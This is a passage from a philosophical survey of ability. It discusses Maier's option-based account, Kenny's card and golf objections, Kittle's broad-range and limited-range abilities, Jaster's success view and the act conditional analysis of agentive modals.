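His 2015 definition also needs an account of which circumstances are similar. Suppose a pianist is serving a life sentence in a prison without a piano. Most circumstances like hers contain no piano, but she still has the general ability to play. So "similar" has to mean similar in her training and health but not in her surroundings. Jaster adds that we sometimes want to know what a person could do in circumstances very different from her own, such as how high an athlete could jump on the moon. In those cases, it is wrong to consider only circumstances similar to the person's actual ones.

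Maier's account also matters for free will. If general abilities are patterns of options, a person who never had any options would have no general abilities either. Maier uses this against semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility even if it rules out the ability to do otherwise. He suspects that semicompatibilists can't concede that people lack options and still credit them with the more general powers that make it fair to blame them. Cyr points out that the argument would also count against Smith, Fara and Vihvelin, who rely on something like a general ability to do otherwise.

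Cyr answers that determinism threatens only the options people don't take. If a woman sings in a deterministic world, she had the option of singing. For her to have the general ability to sing, singing must be an option in enough similar circumstances, and it is an option in every one where she sings. So people can have general abilities even if nobody ever has the option of doing otherwise.

### Tara, Kara and Kenny's objections

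The 2018 paper reaches options by another route, through the view that ability is a kind of possibility. In its simplest form, this view holds that someone is able to do A if and only if there is at least one possible world, among those that matter, in which she does A. Kenny argued that if this were right, two principles about possibility would also hold for ability. With ◊ for "it is possible that", they are:

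- **T:** *p → ◊p.* If someone does A, she is able to do A.
- **K:** *◊(p or q) → (◊p or ◊q).* If someone is able to do A or B, then she is able to do A or she is able to do B.

He thought both were false of ability. His counterexample to T was a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Maier's version is Tara, a novice golfer who misses most of her shots but happens to hit a hole-in-one.

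Maier thinks Tara is able to hit a hole-in-one in one sense but not in another. An account that treats ability as a single kind of possibility can give only one answer. Some kinds of possibility satisfy T. For example, whatever happens is possible according to the laws of nature. Moral permissibility does not satisfy T, since people do things that are not permissible. If ability satisfies T, it is puzzling that we hesitate to say Tara is able to hit a hole-in-one, and if it doesn't, it is puzzling that we hesitate to deny it.

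A defender of the simple view can avoid Kenny's objection to T by adopting a logic that doesn't include it. This doesn't work for K, which belongs to every "normal" modal logic, meaning every logic that meets the minimum conditions of Saul Kripke's standard semantics for possibility. Maier's counterexample to K is Kara, who is about to draw one card from a shuffled pack. The simple view goes wrong as follows:

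1. Kara is able to draw a card that is red or black, so there is a relevant world in which she draws one.
2. In that world the card is either red or black.
3. If it is red, there is a relevant world in which she draws a red card, so she is able to draw a red card. If it is black, she is able to draw a black card.

But Kara isn't able to draw a red card on request, or a black one. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

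Someone could resist his verdict on Kara by using Mandelkern's rule, which gives a 50% chance that she is able to draw a red card. They could then say that she is able to draw one of the colours, although nobody yet knows which. Kenny's words "on request" make that hard to accept, because they suggest that she must be able to choose the colour. The argument against K therefore depends on the idea that ability requires control, which Mandelkern rejects.

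### Why "some" asks too little and "every" too much

Mark Brown answered Kenny in 1988 by considering sets of worlds instead of single worlds. On his view, someone is able to do A if she does A in every world in some relevant set. We can think of the set as all the ways things might turn out if she acted in a certain way. Kara draws a red or black card in every world in her set, but the card is red in only some of them and black in the rest. So she is able to draw a red or black card, but she is not able to draw a red one and not able to draw a black one. K therefore fails, as Kenny wanted.

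But Brown's condition is too strict for Gina, an excellent golfer who almost always sinks a short putt. She is bound to miss in some of the worlds in her set. Brown's view then implies that she isn't able to sink the putt she is facing, and most of us would lose many abilities in the same way, since we can rarely guarantee success.

We could relax the condition to success in at least one world in the set. Charles Cross proposed roughly this in 1986, using worlds in which conditions are favourable for exercising the ability. Gina easily meets this condition, but so does Tara, and so would anyone who succeeded once in favourable conditions but almost always failed.

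Logicians have also tried stit theory, short for "sees to it that". Roughly, an agent sees to it that something is the case if she acts in a way that guarantees it, whatever else happens. In John Horty and Nuel Belnap's 1995 version, being able to do A means that it is possible that one sees to it that one does A. This explains our divided response to Tara. It is possible that she hits a hole-in-one, because she did, but it isn't possible that she *sees to it* that she does. The 1995 version still has difficulty with Gina. She can't guarantee a short putt, so she never sees to it that she sinks one, even when the ball goes in.

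Maier concludes that ability requires success in more than one case but not in every case, and that neither "some" nor "every" captures this. He is right about those two words, but one could require success in *enough* of the worlds. Gina would pass and Tara would fail. Kara would draw a red card in only half the worlds, so she would also fail if "enough" means well over half. Whittle and Vihvelin had already used suitable proportions, as had Maier in 2015. Recent views mentioned in the encyclopedia also require the agent to succeed reliably enough across nearby worlds. So Gina's case counts against Brown's proposal, but it doesn't show that possible worlds are the wrong tool for analysing general ability.

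### "Generally"

Maier turns instead to what linguists call generics. "Cats have four legs" is true although some cats have three, and "Ann smokes" can be true while Ann isn't smoking. In 1999 the linguist Rajesh Bhatt used generics to explain why "Sara was able to swim yesterday" can mean either that she had the ability or that she actually swam. French uses different verb forms for the two meanings. *Sara pouvait nager hier* means only that she had the ability, while *Sara a pu nager hier* is true only if she swam.

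Bhatt proposed that "is able to" means "manages to" on one reading and "generally manages to" on the other. Tara managed to hit a hole-in-one but doesn't generally manage to. Gina generally manages to sink short putts. Kara generally manages to draw a card that is red or black, but she doesn't generally manage to draw a red one, nor does she generally manage to draw a black one. Likewise, newborn babies are generally male or female, but they are neither generally male nor generally female.

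The problem with Bhatt's proposal is that we are able to do many things we never do. In Maier's example, he never reads *War and Peace*. He is still able to read it in translation, but not in Russian, although he has never managed to do either. Bhatt replied that some generics are true without any instances. "Sally handles the mail from Antarctica" may be true even if no such mail ever comes. But such generics are unusual, while unused abilities are common, and Bhatt doesn't explain why it is true that Maier is able to read the translation and false that he is able to read the Russian text.

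Maier keeps Bhatt's two readings but replaces managing to do something with having the option of doing it. If OPT stands for having an action as an option and Gen for the generic "generally", "S is able to A" can mean either of the following:

- *S OPT(A)*: S has the option of doing A.
- *Gen(S OPT(A))*: generally, S has the option of doing A.

The second formula describes general ability. The claim that someone is able to do A is clearly true if she satisfies both formulas and clearly false if she satisfies neither. If she satisfies only one, whether the claim is true depends on the context. Tara had the option of a hole-in-one on that shot but doesn't generally have it. Mele, in his office, generally has the option of golfing but doesn't have it now. Maier generally has the option of reading *War and Peace* in English, even if he never takes it.

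Tense can affect which reading we hear. Maier (2022), in *The Analysis of Ability*, notes that after a lucky throw, "Sasha was able to hit the bull's eye" has a true reading. It is much less clear that "Sasha is able to hit the bull's eye" has one.

The word "generally" still needs explaining. Maier admits that linguists may not have an adequate account of it and calls his own solution partly a "promissory note". Many linguists analyse generics in terms of possible worlds, and if they are right, his account of general ability will depend on possible worlds after all, because it uses this word. If "generally" works like other generics, it also can't just mean "in most cases". "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only adult females lay them. Similarly, it might be true that someone generally has an option even if they have it in only a minority of cases.

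The change from a suitable proportion to "generally" also makes it harder to explain how one golfer is better at short putts than another. Under the 2015 definition, the difference could be how often each golfer has the option, since proportions come in degrees. A generic is either true or false, so the 2018 formula needs something extra to make the comparison.

Bhatt could explain why *Sara a pu nager* implies that Sara swam, because nobody manages to swim without swimming. Maier's formulas don't explain this implication, because people often have options that they don't take. He leaves this as an unsolved problem.

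Maier says that Gina occasionally lacks the option of sinking a short putt, but he doesn't say whether she lacks it every time she misses. If she does, his view matches Honoré's view of Austin's putt. If she doesn't, a player can have the option and still miss, and Maier needs to explain why Tara lacks the option of a hole-in-one on most of her tee shots. The obvious answer, that she isn't good enough at golf, sounds like a claim about her general ability, which her options were supposed to explain. Maier would have to appeal instead to facts about her swing and say why they deprive her of the option.

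### Two principles and no analysis

In his book *Options and Agency* (2022), Maier defends two principles about options, both of which he had already put forward in 2018:

- **Possibility:** If doing A is an option for S, then it is possible that S does A.
- **Performance:** If S performs an act of doing A, then doing A was an option for S.

The options in these principles are options to perform *types* of act, and one event can belong to several types. Maier (2022) explains in *The Simplicity of Options* that someone may both raise her arm and alert the police with a single gesture. By Performance, both acts were options for her.

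We can't determine from either principle when a person has an option that she doesn't take. We could with an analysis of options, but Maier thinks that options can't be analysed. The conditional analysis is one candidate, but the man averse to red candy is a counterexample to it here too. We might add the condition that the person has no psychological obstacle, but Maier replies that it is hard to say what counts as one without mentioning options.

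He regards Christopher Peacocke's 1999 proposal as the most serious attempt to do so. Peacocke adds to the conditional that the possibility of the person's trying must be "close", meaning that we can't reasonably rely on its not happening. If a train carriage is properly sealed, the possibility of toxic fumes getting in is distant. If the fumes are kept out only because some luggage happens to be blocking a gap, it is close. The man with the permanent aversion will never try to take the candy, so the possibility of his trying is distant, and Peacocke's analysis correctly implies that he is unable to take it.

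The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 entry changes the example so that the aversion is an unpredictable mood. While the mood lasts, the person can't take the candy. But the mood could lift at any moment, so the possibility of her trying is close, and she would succeed if she tried. Peacocke's conditions therefore imply that she is able to take it.

On another candidate analysis, doing A is an option for S if and only if she does A in some relevant possible world. In 2015 Maier was willing to grant that an analysis like this might match our judgments in every case. He objected only that we would need the notion of an option, or something like it, to say which worlds are relevant. By 2022 he thought the analysis also gives wrong verdicts, and *The Simplicity of Options* argues for this using Kenny's cards. Drawing a card from the pack is the same as drawing a card that is red or black,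 so anyone who has one option has the other. The argument about Kara then applies to options too.

Maier says the premise most open to attack is that the card has a definite colour in each possible world. Someone could reject it by saying that in some worlds Kara draws a card but there is no fact about which colour it is. This would mean replacing the standard picture of possible worlds with something closer to Brown's sets.

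The same argument applies to ordinary actions such as walking. In every possible world in which someone walks to work, she walks at some exact speed, but she doesn't have the option of walking at precisely that speed, because she can't control her pace so finely. Maier allows that the possible-worlds analysis might work for a being with unlimited precision, which could lift exactly *r* kilograms for any real number *r*. It fails for us because our control is coarse. Options therefore imply possibilities, but for Maier we can't work out a person's options from any list of possibilities.

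### The dartboard

Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, argue that this reasoning doesn't fit well with Performance. A woman throws a dart at a board. She has the option of hitting the board, but she can't control which point she hits, so before the throw it would make no sense for her to deliberate about hitting one exact point. That was Maier's reason for denying that such precise acts are options. Yet once the dart lands on an exact point, Performance implies that hitting that point was an option for her all along.

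The same thing happens with Kara. If she draws a card, she draws a red one or a black one, and by Performance she had the option of drawing that color. So K can fail for her options only if she doesn't draw a card. It is odd for her option of drawing red to depend on whether she went on to draw.

Maier could answer that people often don't know what their options are. In the 2018 paper he says that Tara didn't know she had the option of a hole-in-one, and that it may have been reasonable for her to ignore it. His notes to the 2022 chapter likewise distinguish what a person should have deliberated about, given what she knew, from what she should have deliberated about regardless of what she knew.

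This reply works for the glass of gin, because someone who learns what is in the glass can then decide whether to drink gin. It doesn't work for the dart. If we told the woman where her dart would land, she would have a prediction, but she still couldn't aim at that point and expect to hit it. She lacks control, and Maier relied on that same lack of control when he rejected the possible-worlds analysis.

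Maier's position isn't strictly inconsistent. He could say that there is a hidden fact about where the dart would land, and that the thrower has the option of hitting that point whether or not she throws. But then there would presumably also be a hidden fact about which card Kara would draw, and she would have the option of drawing that colour even if she never drew. K would then hold for options, and Maier would lose his argument against analysing them. Alternatively, he could give up Performance and say that Tara never had the option of a hole-in-one. He would then need another explanation of why it seems right, in one sense, that she was able to hit one. Mele's notion of simple ability would provide that explanation, but the resulting account would no longer be in terms of options.

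### Whether options are familiar enough

If nobody can define options, we need another way to understand them. Maier relies on their role in deliberation and in decision theory, the formal study of how to choose. We can't ask what someone ought to do without comparing the things she could do. In the draft of the 2015 paper that Jaster discusses, Maier adds that options must be determinate, because otherwise decision theory couldn't give determinate advice.

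Jaster doubts that decision theory supplies the notion of an option that Maier needs. She cites a definition from Schwarz, on which doing A is an objective option for someone if some change in her intentions would bring it about. On this definition, a person with a phobia of spiders has the option of touching one, since she would touch it if she intended to. She would have this option nearly all the time, so Maier's definition would wrongly imply that she has the general ability to touch spiders.

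Maier can reject Schwarz's definition. In 2018 he says that his options are in some respects more like what decision theorists call outcomes, and that they differ from the options of decision theory, which often assumes that people know what their options are. He also rejects conditional analyses of options because they ignore psychological obstacles. So the phobia isn't a counterexample to his view, but his answer makes it harder to say that decision theory shows us what options are. Kikkert and Vetter similarly question whether Maier's options are the familiar things people consider when deciding what to do, since a person may never know she has a given option and only two general principles govern options.

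Cyr finds that the word "option" covers two notions. In a loose sense, an option is anything that a person can do or that can happen to her, so winning the lottery is an option for anyone with a ticket. In a stricter sense, an option is something she has the power to bring about. Winning is not an option in this sense for someone buying a ticket, because the very high chance of losing stands between her and the prize. The loose sense fits Performance better, since it covers Tara's lucky shot. But Maier also says that when an agent has an option, nothing stands between her and the act, and this fits the player at the service line much better than it fits Tara.

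Jaster also objects that if options are what decision theory takes them to be, determinism obviously doesn't remove them, which would leave us no way to express the sense in which people in a deterministic world can't do otherwise. In 2015 Maier left it open whether determinism removes options. In the book he argues that it doesn't, while admitting that it seems to. As Kikkert and Vetter explain, he rejects a premise of van Inwagen's consequence argument which says, roughly, that a person with untaken options in a deterministic world would be able to make the past or the laws of nature false. The premise doesn't follow from Possibility or Performance, and he thinks our control over the world is too coarse for it to be true. Kikkert and Vetter reply that he hasn't shown that these two principles are the only ones that govern options.

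### Why reduce abilities and keep options

Maier's *The Analysis of Ability* describes abilities as nothing more than "the linguistic reification of regularities in agents' options". On this view, we notice that someone regularly has a certain option, call this an "ability", and then talk as if the word named a further thing that she has.

Kikkert and Vetter ask why we should reduce abilities and keep options. Maier presents the sparseness of his view as an attraction, but both notions concern what agents can do, and it isn't clear what makes abilities more suspect than options. (Vetter's own view is that an ability is a kind of potentiality, in a different sense from Maier's, and that potentialities are more basic than facts about possible worlds.) Maier's claim that deliberation requires options partly answers the question. A person choosing between the bus and the train needs to know what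 is open to her this morning, and she can ignore what is generally open to her. But general abilities seem just as indispensable when we hire a pianist or plan a course of swimming lessons. Maier also concedes that his view is less sparse in one respect, because a complete list of what exists would have to include people's options.

Jaster's point about non-agentive abilities is a further reason to doubt the reduction. People have the ability to smell, but smelling something is hardly an option they take. Maier can reply that his account covers only abilities to act. Jaster would accept this if he could extend the account to non-agentive abilities, but she doesn't see how he could, because options are essentially options to do things. Her own view explains both kinds of ability by how often success follows the usual trigger, which for actions is an intention.

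Maier discusses sentences in which "able" applies to things that aren't agents. He suggests that when we use them, we take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating a thing as if it had beliefs and aims, and then speak as though it had options. This might explain why we say that a machine is able to crush oranges. It is less convincing for the ability to smell, since a woman who smells smoke is already an agent, and treating her as one doesn't make smelling something she chooses to do.

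## Two ways an ability can be general, 2015 to 2025

When Maier says that Rachel "generally" has the option of speaking Mandarin, he implies both that she may not have it now and that she has it in many kinds of circumstance. Honoré's "as a rule" and Whittle's global abilities combine the same two ideas. Kittle argues that the ideas are independent, and that treating them as one has led philosophers to claim more about free will than their arguments support. He sketched the point in 2015 and developed it in 2022.

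An ability can be general because a person can have it without any present opportunity to use it. Mele, for example, still has the ability to golf while he is sitting in his office. An ability can also be general because it covers a wide range of circumstances. Kittle calls wide-ranging abilities "generic" and narrow ones "specific". Since "specific ability" usually means having both the ability and the opportunity to use it, *broad-range* and *limited-range* are clearer terms for Kittle's distinction.

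### The four memorisers

In Kittle's later version of the Marty example, four people can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, "Philosophy by Numbers" by Orbital. He knows every beat of it and uses it to move through an imagined palace where he places the cards. Mary can use any heavy metal, Marty any classical music, and Margot any music at all. None of them can do it with several kinds of music playing at once.

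Suppose all four are sitting in a silent room. None has the opportunity to memorise a pack, so none has the specific ability to do it now. Their abilities still differ, because Margot's covers far more circumstances than Marvin's. This difference must be between one general ability and another, rather than between general and specific ability.

A violinist can usually manage on a borrowed violin, but Marvin can't do the card trick to someone else's song. This counts against the reply that the performers all have the same ability and just need different equipment, like equally good violinists who own different violins. A host who plans to play Mozart on Saturday and wants a guest to do the trick should invite Marty or Margot, and this is already true on Thursday, when nothing is playing. Once the Mozart starts, Marty and Margot gain the specific ability as well, while Marvin and Mary do not.

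The example also counts against the idea that we should test every ability in normal conditions. Official memory competitions usually take place in near silence, so near silence is the best candidate for normal conditions when memorising cards. All four would fail a test in those conditions, although each can plainly do something that most people can't.

### Why a narrower test doesn't add an opportunity

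Kittle concludes that "able to memorise a pack of cards" doesn't pick out a useful ability until we add its definitional circumstances. To test Marvin's ability, we suppose his song is playing and ask whether he would succeed in a suitable proportion of those cases. It doesn't matter whether the song is actually playing.

This gives Kittle a simple account of opportunity, as any actual situation that matches the definitional circumstances. If D stands for those circumstances, his view comes to this:

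- *General ability:* S would do A in a suitable proportion of possible D-situations.
- *Specific ability:* S has that general ability, and S is in a D-situation now.

In Kittle's example, Dina is able to drive on narrow, icy roads. She can have the general ability in July, but she has the specific ability only when she is on such a road. We could narrow the ability by adding high winds, darkness and a particular bend, until it covered a single possible situation described in every detail. That would change the situation we imagine when we test her ability, but it wouldn't give her an opportunity to drive in it. So an ability can still be general, in the sense that she can have it without an opportunity to use it, however narrow it is.

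The account of opportunity has a weakness, however. Suppose Dina is in her car on a narrow, icy road, and a fallen tree blocks the way. She is in a D-situation, and she would succeed in most D-situations, because few of them contain fallen trees. The definition therefore wrongly implies that she has the specific ability to drive on. Kittle could add "with no fallen trees" to D, but he would then have to exclude every other obstacle too. Fara's kazoo example raises the same problem for conditional analyses of dispositions.

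### Dina and Dan

If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can also drive on them in calm weather, and she can drive. A single driving ability seems to explain this, so someone might doubt that she has a separate ability for each kind of road. Kittle agrees that her various abilities may depend on the same internal properties, but he points out that we can infer the easier cases from the hardest one only because each added condition makes driving harder.

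For Dan, a nervous and uncoordinated learner, the added conditions make driving easier. He may be able to drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. Suppose Jacob has to move some heavy boxes down such a road on a fine Sunday, when there will be no traffic. Dan can truthfully say that he is able to help with the driving, but Mieko, who has never had a lesson, can't. If we recognised only broad-range abilities, we would have to say that neither of them can drive, even though Dan can do the driving Jacob needs.

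A broad-range ability always includes some narrower ability. If someone succeeds in 80% of a range of situations, then however we divide the range, she succeeds at least 80% of the time in some part of it. But a narrow ability doesn't guarantee a broader one. Suppose Dan succeeds in nine out of ten situations on empty, wide roads. If we add ninety situations on ordinary roads and he fails in all of them, his success rate falls to 9%.

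Whittle concludes that Sally has the global ability to sing but lacks the local one. Kittle qualifies this by replying that there are indefinitely many local abilities to sing, not just one. Sally lacks the ability to sing in front of her aunt, but she couldn't be a good singer without some others, such as the ability to sing to five hundred people when her aunt isn't on the stage.

### Whittle, and Cyr and Swenson

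Whittle distinguishes global from local abilities by their range. Kittle notes that even her all-in local abilities are general in another sense, because a person can have one without an opportunity to exercise it. Whittle's definition fully specifies a type of case but doesn't require the person to be in one. Whittle had claimed that incompatibilists need all-in local abilities. But compatibilists and incompatibilists who think free will requires the ability to do otherwise usually agree that it also requires an opportunity, so Kittle concludes that they can't have all-in local abilities in mind.

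He is right about the definition, but the mistake is easy to fix. When Whittle applies the idea to Jones, she describes Jones's actual circumstances, with the device already in his brain. She could add to her definition that the circumstances must be actual, and her argument against Fara would still hold.

Taylor Cyr and Philip Swenson's 2019 definition is harder to repair. They say that someone has the general ability to do A if and only if, in a wide range or suitable proportion of circumstances, she would do A if she chose or attempted to. They use this definition to argue that moral responsibility doesn't require a general ability to do otherwise. Kittle points out that it excludes an ability that needs no opportunity but covers only a few circumstances. So even if their argument works, it shows only that responsibility doesn't require a *broad-range* ability to do otherwise.

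In Whittle's example, Olive can disobey only Derek. She lacks any broad-range ability to disobey orders, but she has a limited-range ability to disobey Derek's, and she keeps it while he is away. When he tells her to smash the windows, she also has the opportunity to use it. Olive's responsibility is therefore no evidence that people can be responsible without any general ability to do otherwise.

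### The anaesthetised champion

If any set of circumstances can define an ability, abilities become very easy to have. A referee for Kittle's paper suggested that almost anyone could then claim an ability to beat a tennis champion, as long as the defining circumstances include the champion being anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill.

Kittle accepts that this is a genuine ability. He imagines a man who plans to kidnap a champion, put her in that condition and make her play a match. The kidnapper has never played tennis, so he needs someone else who can beat her. A mediocre player will do, but another beginner won't. This difference between the two candidates is real, and it exists before he has kidnapped anyone. It doesn't follow that the mediocre player can beat a champion in good health, because that is a different ability with different definitional circumstances.

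The reply shows that odd abilities cause no problem as long as we state the circumstances. If the mediocre player tells people only that she "can beat a grand slam champion", they will assume the opponent is healthy, and on that assumption she is wrong. Kittle's account explains her mistake but not which circumstances a speaker may leave unstated.

Kittle also separates both kinds of generality from skill, which Vihvelin thinks is enough for a general ability. Kittle could reliably change a tyre whenever he had to by trying two or three times, without being skilled at it. Many people have a broad-range ability to stay in bed through alarms, sunlight and other interruptions, which takes hardly any skill. An expert at tiddlywinks, however, has a lot of skill that is useful in very few situations.

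### Jaster's success view

Jaster had already offered a way of measuring abilities that helps with the fallen tree. She calls it the success view. For abilities to act, its basic form is:

*S is able to do A if and only if, among the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A, S does A in a high enough proportion.*

The proportion is the number of relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it, divided by the number in which S intends to do it. Jaster distinguishes this "modal success rate" from a person's track record, which covers only actual attempts. A golfer who has never putted in a gale has no track record in gales, but there is still a fact about how often she would succeed. A good track record is evidence of a high modal success rate, but it isn't the ability itself.

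The context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough. For a general ability, we hold fixed the person's stable features and let the rest vary. Most of these features are internal, but Jaster thinks their stability matters more. Someone's general ability to baptise people depends partly on her society's customs, and her ability to impress John depends a good deal on John. For a specific ability, we also hold fixed facts about the person's present situation.

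Suppose a golfer is about to putt in a gale. To test her general ability, we hold fixed her training, eyesight and balance, and vary the weather and everything else about the occasion. She holes the putt in 90 of 100 such situations in which she intends to. To test her specific ability, we hold today's gale fixed as well, and she holes it in only 20 of 100. If having an ability requires success in at least half of the situations, she has the general ability to hole the putt but not the specific ability.

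As in Whittle's account, the gale masks the general ability but stops being a mask once we hold it fixed. The same is true of Dina's fallen tree. If we hold the tree fixed, she never gets past it, so she lacks the specific ability to drive on. We don't need a list of possible obstacles to show this.

We can also hold fixed every fact about the occasion. Assuming determinism, as Jaster does here, this leaves only the actual situation, so the golfer's success rate is either 0% or 100%. This is Honoré's particular "can". Austin's claim about his missed putt makes sense if we hold the green and the weather fixed but let his concentration vary as it normally would, because he would then hole it nearly every time. Jaster doesn't think either choice is the correct one, and a single failure needn't settle whether he could have holed it.

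Jaster suggests that when we say someone could have done otherwise, we usually hold everything fixed except her motivation. For example, a vegetarian could have eaten the meat even though she didn't want to. Jaster also gives a case of specific ability without general ability. A child who can't work most lighters is holding a firecracker and an unusually easy lighter. She can light the firecracker now without having the general ability to light firecrackers.

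The success view gives good answers to two older puzzles. If we hold a patient's coma fixed, there are no situations in which she intends to raise her arm. Calculating her success rate would mean dividing by zero, so she has no rate and therefore no ability. In Kenny's card case, someone who intends to draw a red card succeeds only half the time, which may be too low for an ability to draw red. The success view takes the "enough worlds" approach, which Maier's objections to "some" and "every" did not rule out, but Jaster still has to explain how to measure proportions among infinitely many situations.

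### What is fixed and what we only imagine

Kittle's two kinds of generality reappear in Jaster's account when she considers imagined circumstances. If Fred is in Sumatra, we can test the claim that he can run a marathon in hot weather by holding his present weather fixed. If he is at the North Pole, we have to imagine hot weather because there is none to hold fixed. We consider only hot situations in both cases, but they include his actual situation only if he is in Sumatra.

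Jaster reserves "specific" for abilities that we pick out by holding actual facts fixed. She calls an ability more "local" if the circumstances that limit the relevant situations are more detailed, whether they are actual or imagined. When Fred is at the North Pole, his ability to run in the heat is more local than his ability to run a marathon, but not more specific. This is very close to Kittle's point that someone can have a limited-range ability without an opportunity to exercise it.

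But holding one fact about the present situation fixed doesn't guarantee an opportunity either. Fred may be in Sumatra with his feet chained together. If we hold the weather fixed but not the chains, he will still do well in the test. To show that he can run here and now, we have to hold fixed every present fact that might stop him. Jaster can accept this because she treats specificity as a matter of degree, but then only some of the abilities she calls specific are abilities to do something here and now.

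People can also spoil an action by intending to do it. In one of Jaster's examples, Frieda walks casually until she intends to, and then becomes stiff and self-conscious. The basic version of the success view implies that she is unable to walk casually. Jaster therefore weakens the view so that Frieda's ability may depend on her success when she intends something else, such as getting to the shop, provided that walking casually would count as a success in response to that intention.

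### Trying one thing to do another

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, make a similar move the centre of their theory, which they call the act conditional analysis:

*S can do B if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would do B if S tried to do A.*

When A and B are the same action, the analysis works much like the old conditional analysis, but they can also differ. For example, David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, although if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and spoil it. He would succeed by trying to do something else, such as work on a paper.

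The analysis also helps with missed shots. Jones, a skilled golfer, has an easy shot to the green. He aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust blows his ball off course. If he had aimed to the right, he would have made the shot. That option was available to him, so on this analysis he was able to make the shot even though he tried and missed. The conditional analysis implies that he was unable to make it, just as it implies that Austin was unable to make his putt.

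The answer now depends entirely on which actions are practically available. Lizzie has one chance to win a prize by pressing one of 100 buttons, but she doesn't know which one wins. Suppose it is the seventh. She can press the seventh button, and if she tried to, she would win. Yet it seems wrong to say that she can win. Now suppose the buttons are on the console of a falling plane, where one turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. It seems even worse for Lizzie to tell the crew that she can turn on the autopilot.

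Mandelkern and colleagues therefore make an action's availability depend on which ability is in question. Pressing the seventh button is available when the question is whether Lizzie can press that button, but not when it is whether she can win. As a rule of thumb rather than a definition, they say an action is available for some purpose if the agent could reasonably decide on it for that purpose, which requires her to know that it is a way of achieving it. On a "subjective" reading, only what she knows about her situation counts. On an "objective" reading, we judge availability against all the relevant facts, including any she doesn't know. The claim that Jones was able to make the shot is true on the objective reading because he knew how to play in such a gust, although he didn't know that one was coming.

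This analysis starts with abilities to act at a particular time. Mandelkern and colleagues extend it to general abilities by adding the word "generally", as Maier does. Someone can do B in general if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, there is an action available to her such that she would do B if she tried that action. "George can make great ratatouille" is about situations in which he has the ingredients and tools, so it can be true while his kitchen is empty.

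The word "normal" is open to Kittle's objection about the memorisers. Mandelkern and colleagues can answer that what counts as normal depends on the context, so in a conversation about Marvin, only situations in which his song is playing might count. But then "normal" means little more than "belonging to the definitional circumstances", and a general ability no longer has to be broad in range.

The meaning of an ability claim also depends on where an implied "generally" applies. "John can speak Greek" usually means that, in normal situations, there is something he can try that would result in his speaking Greek. It can also mean that there is something he can try *now*, such as taking lessons, that would make him someone who normally speaks Greek. Maier would call this second kind of ability a potentiality. Mandelkern and colleagues explain both meanings with a single sense of "can".

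### Whether "available" assumes ability

Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, doubt that the act conditional analysis explains what ability is, though they accept that it may be useful for working out when sentences containing "can" are true. Their objection concerns basic actions, which a person can do without doing anything else first, such as raising her arm or deciding where to have lunch. The analysis explains Jones's ability to make the shot in terms of his ability to try aiming to the right, but it doesn't explain what makes him able to try.

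Their example is Mari, who has the familiar phobia of red candy but whose therapist has convinced her that she doesn't. Given what she believes, she could reasonably decide to take a piece from the bowl. On the subjective reading, taking one therefore seems available to her, and in the closest world where she tries, she succeeds. The analysis implies that she is able to take a piece, but her phobia prevents her from even trying.

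The objective reading avoids this result by taking Mari's phobia into account. But the phobia makes taking the candy unavailable only because it leaves her unable to try, and the ability to try is part of what we wanted to explain. Defenders can exclude the phobia with a rule about what is reasonable, but that rule fails when someone is misled about herself. Or they can exclude it by asking what Mari is able to try, which presupposes the ability to try.

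Some abilities don't seem to involve trying. Kearl and Wallace, who take this point from Vetter, give the example of an American football player who sees a gap in the other team's line and runs through it without deciding or trying to do anything. One could answer that he tries without noticing. But if every spontaneous movement counts as trying, the ability to try is so easy to have that it can't explain much about free will, where the dispute is often about whether someone could have tried to act differently.

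David Lewis gave another account in notes published in 2020. He says a person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were slightly different. A phobia is an obstacle in this sense, so Lewis gets the right answer about Mari. But Kearl and Wallace argue that he too assumes the ability to perform basic actions without explaining it.

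This objection limits how a compatibilist can use the analysis by Mandelkern and colleagues, because an incompatibilist can ask whether determinism leaves any untaken action practically available. It doesn't show that they are wrong about Jones, David or Lizzie.

A similar question arises for Jaster's account, because we have to hold Mari's phobia fixed to get the result that she can't take the candy. If we varied the phobia, as we vary the vegetarian's lack of appetite, Mari would intend to take a piece in many of the situations and would usually succeed. Jaster can reply that a phobia lasts and a lack of appetite doesn't, but that wouldn't justify holding fixed the passing mood that caused trouble for Peacocke's analysis. We seem to hold such a mood fixed because we already think the agent can't overcome it.

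### One distinction or several

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that Whittle, Vihvelin and others have each divided abilities into two kinds, in different ways. It leaves open whether each philosopher has described a different real distinction or whether there is a single distinction that only one of them has described correctly. The entry treats Kittle's distinction of range separately from the distinction between general and specific ability. It calls broad-range abilities "global" and limited-range ones "local", and suggests that they differ in degree.

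The memorisers are good evidence for at least two distinctions. Turning on the music gives Margot an opportunity but does not widen the range of her ability. Marvin's range would widen if he were taught to use a second song, though this would not give him an opportunity. Vihvelin's drunk pianist suggests a third distinction, since she has a piano in front of her and has lost none of her training.

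Jaster's account supports a different view, on which all of these are the same kind of ability, judged with different facts held fixed. She can agree that the pianist has an ability when we vary how drunk the pianist is and lacks one when we don't. There are then as many distinctions as there are useful choices of what to hold fixed, and no single one is the real one. On this view, two philosophers who disagree about whether Jones was able to spare the Mayor may both be correct, but if only one distinction is real, at least one of them has misunderstood what an ability is.

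## Six human cases under the five formulations

If Honoré, Mele, Whittle, Vihvelin and Maier describe the same distinction, they should agree about who can do what. Five test cases are already familiar: Mele in his office, a drunk pianist at a piano, a good golfer who misses an easy putt, a beginner who hits a hole-in-one, and Lehrer's man, who can't bring himself to touch the red candy in front of him.

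The sixth case comes from Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency*. Jones is lost in the woods with a map on his phone, but the battery is flat. It would be absurd to insist that he ought to consult the map, though perhaps he ought to try. Schwarz grants that Jones has the general ability to navigate with his phone. But Jones lacks the practical "can", the sense we assume when we tell someone what he ought to do. This sense requires every internal and external precondition of the act to be in place, so that it is entirely up to the agent whether he does it.

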